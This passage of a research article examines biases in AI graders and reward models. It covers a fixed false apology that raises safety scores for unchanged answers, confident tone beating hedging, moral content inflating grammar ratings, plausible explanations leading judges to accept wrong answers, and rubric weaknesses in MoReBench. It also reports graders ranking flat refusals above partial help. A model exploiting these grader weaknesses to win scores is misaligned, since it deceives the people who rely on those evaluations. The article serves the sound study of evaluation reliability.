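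Other results from the same test are harder to defend. On a second set of requests that sounded harmful, two of the reward models ranked full compliance highest regardless of the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. The graders often gave their lowest marks to partial compliance, which gives general information but withholds anything a malicious user could act on. Several graders ranked a flat refusal first when the motive was malicious.

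If partial compliance is as safe as a flat refusal, the graders may have been rewarding explicit statements that the model would not help. But the partial answers in this study were deliberately vague and did not acknowledge that anything had been left out, so a grader could reasonably mark them down as evasive. The graders probably weren't rewarding moral vocabulary, because the flat refusals were short statements that the model couldn't answer, with no mention of harm or ethics.

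These results cast doubt on the idea that Pasch's gap arises entirely because graders reward answers for sounding moral. Measuring how much of the gap is bias would require having independent readers decide which Arena prompts called for a refusal, then checking whether the graders still favoured ethical refusals on the rest.

### An apology in front of an unchanged answer

Safety grading offers a cleaner test, because researchers have added refusal openings to answers that don't refuse. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) collected 4,606 responses from various models to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit material and child sexual abuse material. They then made a copy of each response with a fixed apology at the front, saying that the model cannot respond, and left the rest of the text unchanged.

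Eleven graders from five model families compared each original with its copy and judged which was safer or declared a tie. A tie was the right verdict, since both contained the same harmful or harmless material. The score is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the copy with the apology minus the share in which it chose the original, averaged over both presentation orders. The table's final column comes from a more realistic test, described below.

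| Grader | Net preference for the apology | Shift in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46% | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 39% | 1 |
| Command R Plus | -2% | 1 |
| Command R | -49% | -8 |

GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time (the maximum is 98% in the paper's text and 97% in its table). This shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a strong one, because when two texts differ by only one sentence, even a very weak preference for that sentence can decide every pair.

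In a more realistic test, where the responses also differed in other ways, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired responses from two models, added the apology to everything one model had written, and measured the change in that model's win rate. The largest shift was 15 points. That is far below 97 but still a serious error, because a model that had won half of its comparisons would now win about 65% without being any safer. Swapping the order of the answers had an even larger effect with some graders, up to 29 points.

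The apology is much better evidence of misplaced credit than the Arena votes, because the added sentence is false and there is no dangerous rival answer for the grader to penalize. Both studies included GPT-4o, so at least one of Pasch's graders was susceptible to this cue. But apologies can't easily explain why his graders favored ethical refusals over technical ones, since technical refusals often open with an apology too, as one of his examples does.

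Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that graders associate apologies with safety because models usually apologize when they refuse an unsafe request. That may be right, but graders don't favor every feature that is common in safe answers. Safe answers about misinformation often cite sources, yet when the researchers added a fake source to a response, about half of the graders marked the response down and none showed a significant preference for it. Lengthening a response without changing its meaning changed win rates by at most about 2 points, which fits the weak length effects that some audits of general chat have found.

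A developer couldn't have spotted the problem by checking how often a grader agrees with people. Larger models generally agreed with the human safety annotators more than smaller ones did, but they were not consistently better at ignoring the apology. If most of the safe answers in a test set contain apologies, a grader can agree with the annotators by favoring answers that apologize.

All eleven graders date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may not behave the same way. The task also differs from moral grading. An announced refusal might be relevant evidence when a grader is asked which text is safer, but an apology is less relevant to whether an argument weighs Tom's job against the patients' safety. No one seems to have run the apology test on moral answers.

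### When moral content affects other ratings

An answer can be well written but morally wrong, or the reverse, and a single score for overall quality has to cover both writing and morality. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models distinguish these two kinds of goodness.

The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, such as selling fake cancer medicine and donating a kidney to a stranger. They made four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, for a total of 68. Some people rated the sentences for morality and others for grammar, with an average of 41 ratings per sentence. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. A second set of 68 sentences mentioned an object in the background, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist, and the models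 rated economic value.

In many models, the morality of the action affected the rating for grammar. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, gave an average of -3.77 on a scale from -10 to 10 to a correctly written sentence about someone abandoning their children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about someone spending their retirement savings on clean water for villages. The correlations for six of the models show how widely the effect varied:

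| Model | Grammar rating with human moral rating | Price rating with human moral rating | Moral rating with human grammar rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The last column is about the same as the human figure. Bad grammar hardly affected the moral ratings given by the models that Cho and colleagues examined closely, even when moral content strongly affected the models' grammar ratings. The effect on grammar ratings appeared mainly in open-weight models, and the large closed models didn't show it.

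The results for price are less convincing. The models rated the economic value of each sentence, and a model might reasonably have counted a donated kidney or a clean-water project as well as the watch. Cho and colleagues compared the ratings with retail prices and had no human ratings of economic value, so it isn't clear that people would have ignored the action.

An experiment on the models' internal activity supports the idea that moral content interferes with their other ratings. Cho and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on moral and immoral sentences to find the direction in which the two differed. When they reversed the activity along that direction, the model's grammar ratings moved closer to the human ones, and the correlation between Qwen 2.5 7B's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as high as 0.55. Moral content was also entangled with the other qualities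 inside models trained only to predict text, so training on human feedback isn't needed to produce the effect.

This asymmetry could make moral content count twice when a grader is asked about overall quality. Suppose two answers to Ruth are equally clear and well argued, but one advises her to report Tom and the other advises a private talk. A grader that rates the private talk as less moral might also lower that answer's marks for clarity and logic, and a single overall score would hide this. A grader asked only about morality would be less affected, at least by poor grammar, and the experiment gives no reason to think that polished sentences raise a moral rating.

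That is some support for asking narrow questions, but a narrow question can still be the wrong one. Rating how moral an action is differs from rating how well someone has reasoned about it. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how easily a prompt can mix the two. Its pilot study used GPT-4o mini to score the ethical soundness of 7,680 reasoning steps. The prompt asked for each step's "morality level", from 0 (completely immoral) through 50 (neutral or ambiguous) to 100 (perfectly moral).

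Sound moral reasoning often includes steps that would score badly on that scale. To advise Ruth well, a model has to consider that she could keep quiet and that nobody would ever find out. It needs to raise this possibility to explain why it doesn't settle the matter, but as a single step the thought looks immoral or neutral at best. The ornate answer's statement that patients' wellbeing must always remain paramount would probably get a high score, even though it adds nothing to the reasoning. A grader could therefore follow a prompt like this exactly and still reward noble sentiments.

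### Moral words with the reasoning held constant

None of these studies measures how much credit moral vocabulary earns by itself. Cho and colleagues varied what people did, and their sentence about donating a kidney contains no moral terms. Ethical refusals contain moral language, but they also withhold the answer. A direct test would compare the grades of two moral answers with the same content, one of which has added words such as "integrity", "dignity" or "duty". No such experiment appears to have been published.

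The closest evidence comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), which examined how ten leading reward models ranked single words as responses to short prompts. Some of the words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to detect moral themes in text. The rankings differed between reward models built on Google's Gemma and those built on Meta's Llama, so moral words probably don't earn the same bonus from every grader. But a preference between isolated words may disappear in a 300-word answer, which gives a grader much more to evaluate.

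*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a suitable design for this question but tests different cues. Its team altered answers to add features such as jargon, vagueness or flattery, then compared which answers graders, reward models and people preferred. Graders and reward models both chose vague answers, which made many broad claims with few specifics, more often than people did. Reward models also favoured jargon more than people did. The ornate answer about Ruth is vague and uses the technical names of three ethical theories, so these preferences might well help it. But they would reward its vagueness and terminology, and the same padding without any moral words might do just as well.

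Other experiments on moral judgement change the dilemma instead of the answer. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), models rated the acceptability of a situation in its original form and with positive or negative emotions added. The prompt showed all three versions together and told the model to consider how much the emotions changed its judgement, which may have encouraged it to find a difference. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered details of the scenarios and found that even a trivial addition, such as mentioning that a conversation took place over breakfast, reversed 6.9% of verdicts. These results indicate that irrelevant wording can affect a model's moral judgement, but they don't show whether it also affects how the model assesses someone else's argument.

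One reason for the gap in the research may be that moral words are hard to add without changing what an answer claims. The plain answer says that Ruth should report the incident. Changing this to "Ruth has a duty to report it" makes the claim stronger, because people can have good reason to do things they have no duty to do. The safest additions are solemn phrases that add no claims, such as calling the decision "profoundly difficult" or the values "deeply held". These also make the answer longer, so the experiment would need another version with the same number of extra words and no moral content.

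## Does a confident tone score better than a hedged one?

The ornate answer about Ruth sounds confident but commits to nothing, while the plain answer commits to a position and adds a condition. A grader that responds to tone could misjudge either. In published tests, graders usually score hedged answers below confident ones, mostly because they penalize hedging and only occasionally because they reward confidence. Those tests used factual questions, research papers and job interviews, and none appears to have used moral answers.

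### Why hedging is harder to grade in ethics

In mathematics, a hedge describes the writer's state of mind and doesn't change whether the answer is right. Someone who writes "I'm not sure, but I think the first prime above 50 is 53" has still given the correct answer. In ethics, though, how sure an answer sounds is often part of what it claims. When there are strong reasons on both sides, "Ruth should probably report it" may be more accurate than "Ruth must obviously report it".

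People disagree about many everyday dilemmas. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people read 100 of them and chose the preferable action. They agreed only moderately on the choice (kappa 0.32 to 0.36), but almost perfectly (0.92) on what would be best for the person described. Individuals can also be undecided. In the kidney-allocation dilemmas of *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), human respondents expressed indecision far more often than language models did, even when the models were given an explicit option to do so. The paper argues that indecision can signal an unresolved moral conflict or a need for more deliberation. A grader that penalizes all hesitation will therefore give lower scores to some good reasoning.

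A grader that rewards hesitation has the opposite problem, because it also rewards evasion. The *MoReBench* prompt that asked for intellectual humility also asked for a distinct conclusion, which is sensible because an answer can include both a recommendation and a level of confidence. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) shows one way to separate them. Models stated their decisions on 20 established dilemmas in free text, and a second model labelled each decision, using separate labels for "no clear commitment" and refusal.

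Counting hedging words is a poor substitute for that check. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measures tone with a list that includes "might", "could", "may" and "probably". Each of the two answers about Ruth contains exactly one word from the list, so the ornate answer would be rated less hedged because it is longer. The plain answer's useful hedge, which begins with "if", isn't counted.

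### Older graders marked hedged answers down

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested five graders on factual questions. They took 2,000 answers that people had already marked as correct or incorrect and had GPT-4o add a phrase expressing either certainty or doubt. Human annotators then checked the results. The graders also saw a reference answer, so they had no need to rely on tone. The table shows how often they accepted correct answers written by GPT-4:

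| Grader | No added phrase | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

A confident tone didn't raise acceptance with any of the five graders, and it slightly lowered acceptance with most. Hedging lowered it much more with two of them, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted hedged answers slightly more often.

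The second part of the test used 823 pairs in which one answer followed an instruction correctly and the other did not. When only the correct answer was hedged, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, so the smaller model chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. When the wrong answer was also made to sound certain, both graders chose the hedged correct answer slightly more often than when only the correct answer was hedged.

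Hedging can reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the grader, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons, but only 22.8% after Lee and colleagues added hedges to its answers. Hedges barely affected the same grader's judgments when it had a reference answer to check against, which a grader of moral answers lacks. Tone also made almost no difference when nine people marked 100 of the factual answers, with three people per version and accuracies of 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%. That is a small sample, and people might react differently to moral advice.

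Tone also includes emotion and apparent authority. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both using CALM, a framework covering 12 biases, on six graders including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In the emotion test, GPT-4o rewrote answers to mathematics and science questions in an emotional tone. Graders kept their original verdict in 65% to 80% of pairs, compared with at least 97% when they judged an unchanged pair twice. They generally preferred the unemotional version. A cheerful tone did the least harm and a fearful one the most.

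Compassion may not lower a moral answer's score, because it can be relevant to the question, as sympathy for Tom is to what Ruth should do. Despair is out of place in a comparison of two decimals, which is one of CALM's examples.

To test the effect of authority, Ye and colleagues added fake citations to answers in 150 pairs. Graders kept the same verdict in 66% to 87% of these pairs, compared with 86% to 93% of unchanged pairs. Consistency fell by only one percentage point for GPT-4 Turbo but by 24 points for ChatGPT. These rates don't distinguish changes that favoured the answer with fake citations from changes that went against it. Ye and colleagues describe a grader that openly favoured answers for their fake citations, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found no such preference for fake sources in their safety tests. Neither the authority test nor the emotion test in CALM measures confidence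 directly, since a fake citation adds a false claim of support and an emotional answer can be confident or hesitant.

### Newer graders still penalize hedging

The closest thing to a 2026 replication comes from peer review. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, took 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in a confident and a hedged style, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Six graders reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10. The first three columns of figures show the share of papers in which each version scored higher, or both scored the same:

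| Grader | Confident higher | Hedged higher | Tie | Average scores (confident, hedged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6, 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6, 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7, 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2, 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0, 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1, 5.3 |

All six models favoured the confident version. The average differences were under one point, but many papers scored near the acceptance threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the hedged version of 2.8%. Yet it agreed with human reviewers more than the other five models did, and more than the reviewers agreed with one another (0.882 against 0.835).

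The penalty for hedging explains most of the gap between confident and hedged papers. Hedged papers scored below the originals with every grader, but confident papers scored significantly above the originals only with GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3. In a further test with GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, adding hedges to confident papers lowered scores with all three, while adding emphatic words to hedged papers didn't reliably raise them.

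The experiment also compared heavy hedging with a fairly normal style, since the hedged versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. The hedged papers also scored lower on a measure of factual consistency (0.895 against 0.965). The hedges themselves caused part of that drop, but the rewriting may also have weakened some papers' claims, which a reviewer could fairly mark down.

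*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports a similar preference in job interviews, where language models evaluating candidates gave confident answers an average score of 3.276 and hedged answers 2.610. An employer might have some reason to value confidence, but someone grading moral reasoning has less reason to, unless the hedges make the recommendation unclear.

### Has the grader become lenient, or lost its judgement?

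When a change of tone leads a grader to accept more bad answers, there are two possible explanations. The grader may have lowered its standard for everything, or it may have become worse at telling good answers from bad. Signal detection theory separates these failures with two numbers. Let H be the share of good answers that the grader accepts and F the share of bad ones:

sensitivity = z(H) - z(F)

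criterion = -[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about -0.84. Higher sensitivity means that the grader separates good answers from bad ones better. A negative criterion means that it leans towards accepting answers, and a positive one that it leans towards rejecting them. Here is an invented grader before and after each kind of failure, with accuracy calculated for equal numbers of good and bad answers:

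| Grader | H | F | Sensitivity | Criterion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| More lenient | 0.90 | 0.36 | 1.64 | -0.46 | 77% |
| Worse at telling them apart | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |

The lenient grader accepts almost twice as many bad answers, although its sensitivity stays near 1.65 and its accuracy falls by only three points. A stricter threshold could undo that change, but changing the threshold would not restore the third grader's ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

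Leniency still distorts a ranking if only some answers trigger it. Suppose the grader applies the second row's standard to confident answers and the first row's to hedged ones. A model that always sounds confident will then get 36% of its bad answers accepted, while an equally good model that always hedges will get only 20% accepted.

Sensitivity and the criterion don't separate perfectly in practice. *Represented but misread* (2026) tried to shift models' response bias as they decided whether to label texts "AI". In the 14 comparisons without floor or ceiling effects, the criterion, which measures that bias, shifted reliably every time, but sensitivity also shifted reliably in three.

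The formulas help explain the penalty for hedging in factual answers. Based on the accuracy figures that Lee and colleagues published, hedging in GPT-4's answers raised GPT-4o's criterion from -0.27 to 0.29 and lowered its sensitivity from 2.37 to 1.84. For answers from Bing's chatbot, the criterion rose from -0.11 to 0.16, while sensitivity barely changed (2.23 to 2.18). Hedging therefore made GPT-4o stricter with both sets of answers, but it clearly reduced GPT-4o's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones only for GPT-4's answers. Each set had only about 155 incorrect answers, so the sensitivity figures are rough.

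### Plausible explanations make graders more lenient

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, used the same measures to study how an explanation affects a grader, but with visual questions, not moral ones. A grader saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The questions covered medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there.

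The main set had 180 questions, with 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. Cai and colleagues kept each answer fixed and changed only the explanation beside it. GPT-5.4 mini wrote ordinary justifications, step-by-step reasoning and arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques. There were two controls: an empty explanation that claimed careful study of the image but named nothing in it, and an explanation taken from a different question. The averages for 14 graders were:

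| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | -0.39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | -0.45 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | -0.39 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 |
| From another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 |

Ordinary explanations shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. They made graders accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, without a clear change in average sensitivity. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, but the rate at which graders rejected wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points.

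The questions were hard, and the graders accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. But the effect also appeared on 70 easy questions, which the graders answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. On these, persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers the graders rejected from 84% to 77%.

The persuasion was fairly mild. Three models rated its rhetoric from 1 to 5, and no technique averaged as high as 3. The persuasive versions also kept the evidence from the step-by-step reasoning, so they show that rhetoric added little to an already plausible explanation. The empty explanation is better evidence about tone, because its claims of thoroughness did not raise scores by themselves. This suggests that graders were responding to specific support for the answer.

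The effect varied by grader. The rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average among the eight open-weight models and by 4 to 13 points in four of the six closed ones, but it rose in the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Cai and colleagues kept the closed models' reasoning at the lowest available setting, so the results may not hold for graders that reason for longer. Telling graders to be conservative about accepting answers raised the average rejection rate for wrong answers by about a quarter, but it didn't help every model.

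Explanations can also make graders stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five graders to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. When a recommendation came with a longer account of how the assistant had supposedly verified it, the graders still caught nearly every error, but some rejected more correct recommendations. In the most affected grader, wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while the two Claude models barely changed. Chen and colleagues had told the graders that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and always showed them the review that exposed each error. Many of the wrongful rejections occurred because the reviews didn't say which restaurant they described. Labelling the reviews reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

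Neither result carries over directly to moral grading. An explanation can't change what an image shows or what a restaurant charges, so a grader should reach the same verdict with or without it. In a moral answer, the explanation is much of what the grader assesses, and a good reason should raise the score. A grader would make a comparable mistake if it gave credit for a plausible reason that doesn't support the advice, such as "no patient came to harm" as a reason for Ruth to stay silent. To detect this mistake, researchers would need experts to label the reasoning as good or bad, because a grader's acceptance rate alone can't show whether the grader is too lenient.

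## Does a rubric of specific criteria keep style from counting?

A rubric narrows the question a grader has to answer. When asked only how good an answer to Ruth is, the grader may respond to its length, its compassion or how sure it sounds. Asking whether the answer advises Ruth to help conceal the incident gives the grader one thing to look for, and a solemn tone has no bearing on it.

A rubric also limits the damage from a single grading mistake. In the mountaineering case from *MoReBench*, no criterion is worth more than 3 of the 51 points, so one lenient verdict raises the score by at most 6 points out of 100. A developer can also find the lenient verdict, which isn't possible when the grader gives only an overall score.

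These safeguards work best against random errors, which tend to cancel out over 20 criteria, but a bias towards fluent moral prose would push every borderline verdict in the same direction. Five lenient verdicts on 2-point criteria would add 10 of the 51 points, or about 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. The size of this effect depends largely on how many criteria leave room for leniency.

### Naming a consideration is easier than weighing it

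A criterion can be specific about its subject and still ask very little of the answer. These three all concern the patients on Ruth's ward:

| Criterion | Plain answer | Ornate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the patients' interests | Yes | Yes |
| Weighs the patients' interests against Tom's job | Yes | Debatable |
| Gives a reason why the patients' interests do or don't outweigh Tom's job | Yes | No |

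The ornate answer calls the patients' wellbeing paramount, so it clearly identifies their interests. Graders could disagree about whether it weighs them against Tom's job. "Paramount" puts the patients first, but the next sentence turns to empathy for Tom, and the answer never uses this ranking to decide what Ruth should do. It also gives no reason for the ranking, so a grader looking for one wouldn't find it. The plain answer does give a reason: silence would protect Tom by leaving the next patients with a risk they know nothing about.

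Under MoReBench's instructions, the "logical process" criteria should check whether a response gives the considerations weights or priorities and justifies how they combine. The mountaineering rubric, which the paper prints as an example, falls short of this. Each of its seven logical process criteria checks for a single point, such as that turning back would put grant funding in jeopardy. Only one of the rubric's 20 criteria uses the word "weighs", and the expert put it under "identifying". On this case, a high score for logical process wouldn't show that a model had weighed anything, and a low score might only mean that its answer left out points such as the grant funding. Other rubrics in the benchmark may be stricter.

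A grader can sometimes distinguish between an answer that only mentions a consideration and one that uses it in its reasoning, if the criterion requires the latter. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalysed the public half of MoReBench with the benchmark's own grader, GPT-oss-120b. In one of their examples, DeepSeek V3.2 advises a research leader on whether to retract a paper when a co-author objects. The grader gave the answer credit for acknowledging the legal risks, including a defamation lawsuit, but not on a criterion that also required it to explain how the legal consequences affected the reasoning. This is only one example, but it suggests that whoever writes the criteria has some control over whether a passing mention earns credit.

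### What the stress test covered

In MoReBench's stress test, the experts' low-, medium- and high-quality arguments received clearly different scores, although all were about 500 words long. The instructions compared the three levels to the reasoning of a middle-school pupil, a college student and a trained philosopher. But the levels differed in which considerations they covered as well as in how well they weighed them. Low-quality arguments were meant to ignore important considerations, medium ones to miss some, and high-quality ones to analyse them all. A rubric that only counted how many considerations an argument mentioned would therefore have ranked the levels correctly too. Testing whether the rubrics reward weighing would require arguments that raise every consideration without weighing them, and the instructions didn't ask for any.

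The medium level comes closest, because its arguments used more sophisticated vocabulary but were meant to integrate competing values poorly. According to *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, the rubrics can distinguish bad reasoning from good but have trouble separating medium from high. That is compatible with a significant difference across all three levels, since the low-quality arguments could account for most of it. If the summary is right, the test is less reassuring about sophisticated vocabulary than the overall result suggests.

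The two sets of high-quality arguments supported opposite conclusions and averaged 0.53 and 0.55 (p = 0.56). These averages are hard to compare with the scores of language models because the paper's prose and its printed formula describe different scales.

The models' scores evidently use the 0-to-100 scale described in the paper's text, not the printed formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking traces satisfied about a third of the criteria or fewer on every dimension except harmless outcome, so the printed formula would have given them a negative score, but their reported score is 36.1. The length-corrected scores start from the same figures, so they use the 0-to-100 scale too. However, the team says it applied the printed formula to the experts' arguments. If it did so literally, the experts' scores of 0.53 and 0.55 lie on a scale from -1 to 1 and convert to 76.5 and 77.5 out of 100. If the team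 used the same scale as for the models, they convert to 53 and 55.

The models' final responses averaged between 63.4 and 77.6 on the benchmark. Depending on how the stress test's scale is read, the philosophers' best arguments would either match the highest-scoring model or fall below every model. Zhu and Lazar write that, without a human comparison on the same task, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person would get. The stress test could supply a rough comparison if its scale were clear.

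Arguments written to a philosopher's standard missed between a quarter and a half of the available points. The 500-word limit may explain some of the shortfall, but it is still hard to reconcile with the instruction that criteria should describe what most good responses would include.

### Models cover more in a list than in an argument

Zhu and Lazar believe that many of the criteria are too narrow and that models reason better than their scores on MoReBench imply. They began by giving models the experts' task. For 100 dilemmas, seven models each wrote a rubric, and GPT-oss-120b checked how much of the experts' rubric it covered. The table compares this with the scores for the same models' argued answers:

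| Model | Coverage by the model's rubric | Score for the model's argued answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Models can evidently list more considerations than they put into an answer. Part of the gap arises because the rubric-writing prompt required at least 20 criteria, whereas someone asking for advice doesn't usually want 20 separate points. Zhu and Lazar argue that an answer can leave out some relevant considerations and still be competent, and this seems right.

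The grader also applied a different test for each column. For an argued answer, it decided whether the response met the criterion. For a model's rubric, it decided whether any item made "the same underlying evaluative point", even if the item expressed it as a failure or a bad outcome. On negative criteria, an argued answer earned points by avoiding the error, while a rubric earned them by warning against it. The gap of 12 to 33 points therefore doesn't measure precisely how much knowledge the models left out of their argued answers.

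The coverage check may also be lenient. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the experts' rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the four small models trailed the three large ones by about 3 points in coverage, compared with about 15 in their argued answers. Nearly every model may be able to identify what matters in a dilemma, or a list of general criteria, such as considering everyone affected, may match almost anything an expert writes. Checking each expert rubric against a model's list for a different dilemma would show how many matches come from generic wording, but Zhu and Lazar report no such control.

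They also compared the texts by the similarity of their numerical representations and found close matches for only 53.5% of the experts' points across all 500 public dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar warn that this method can miss a match when the same concern is worded differently, so it probably understates the overlap.

The models' rubrics also contained points that the experts had left out. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in an expert's. They had selected dilemmas where the experts seemed to have the most unique points, which should have favoured the experts. Longer rubrics explain some of the models' advantage. GPT-5.4, which had the highest ratio of model-only to expert-only points, wrote about 36 criteria per case in another sample of dilemmas, compared with the experts' 23. But Gemini 2.5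 Pro's rubrics were about as long as the experts' and still had 1.6 unique points for every unique expert point.

About 45% of the models' additions concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way or suggesting concrete steps. The experts' additions more often concerned consequences. In one dilemma, a music journalist could write a celebratory article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations. Only the expert's rubric included the possibility that another journalist might write the article anyway, and only GPT-5.4's included consulting an editor. Zhu and Lazar concede that some people wouldn't count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration.

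Some of the models' additions help a grader detect style, and others make it harder. The ornate answer about Ruth would easily pass a criterion that asks for balanced framing. But the models' rubrics also had 816 unique points about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, compared with 102 in the experts' rubrics, and a strict grader should fail the ornate answer on those points.

### What happened when the criteria became more general

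A list of considerations can't show whether a model can weigh them, so Zhu and Lazar returned to the models' argued answers and asked why those answers scored so low.

They paired criteria from the experts' and the models' rubrics that made similar points, then had GPT-oss-120b apply both to the same answer. Across 5,181 pairs, answers met 81.4% of the experts' criteria and 89.4% of the models'. Some of this gap came from the method, which could pair a general criterion with a more specific one. Among the 275 most similar pairs, the gap shrank to 4 points. Even in these pairs, the expert's criterion sometimes required more. One required an answer to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room was both suitable and humane for a German shepherd, while the model's criterion required only that the answer consider the dog's welfare and living conditions.

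Next, they rewrote the experts' criteria. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against the rule that a criterion should describe what most good responses would include. It proposed a new version of each one that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced the proposals. This changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. GPT-oss-120b then scored the models' existing answers again:

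| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| Average of all 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

Almost all of the increase came from the criteria whose wording had changed. In five models examined more closely, scores on those criteria rose from 52–59 to 94–97, while scores on the unchanged criteria stayed between 84 and 89.

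### Better reasoning or easier criteria?

Zhu and Lazar conclude that overly specific criteria had hidden the models' ability to reason. Some of the original criteria were narrow. In a case about someone hesitating to take prescribed medication, one criterion required the answer to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. A thoughtful answer could easily leave that out. The models' high scores on the unchanged criteria also fit this explanation, as do the points that the philosophers' own arguments missed.

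The evidence that 44% of the criteria needed rewriting is weaker, because it comes from language models. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, three models from different developers each judged whether criteria were general enough. On average, they passed 60% of the experts' criteria and 81% of those written by models. But they unanimously failed only 24% of the experts' criteria. Zhu and Lazar don't report having human experts check whether the rewritten versions preserved the original points.

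The other explanation is that the new criteria are easier to satisfy just by mentioning the relevant points. The rewritten precedent criterion requires an answer to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation while considering the user's reasons for hesitating. An answer could probably do that in a sentence without establishing which matters more. The narrow range of scores on the rewritten criteria fits this explanation too, since a criterion that nearly every answer passes can't be used to distinguish good reasoning from bad.

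At least one rewrite made a criterion more demanding. In a case about a possible medical emergency, the original criterion required one conditional point about panic attacks and calming techniques. The new version requires the answer to weigh the limited role of calming techniques against the chance that the user needs urgent help. The rewriting also didn't create the near-tie between small and large models, since Gemma 3 4B was already within a point of GPT-5.4 on the original criteria. Either Gemma reasons surprisingly well or neither version of the rubric measures what it lacks.

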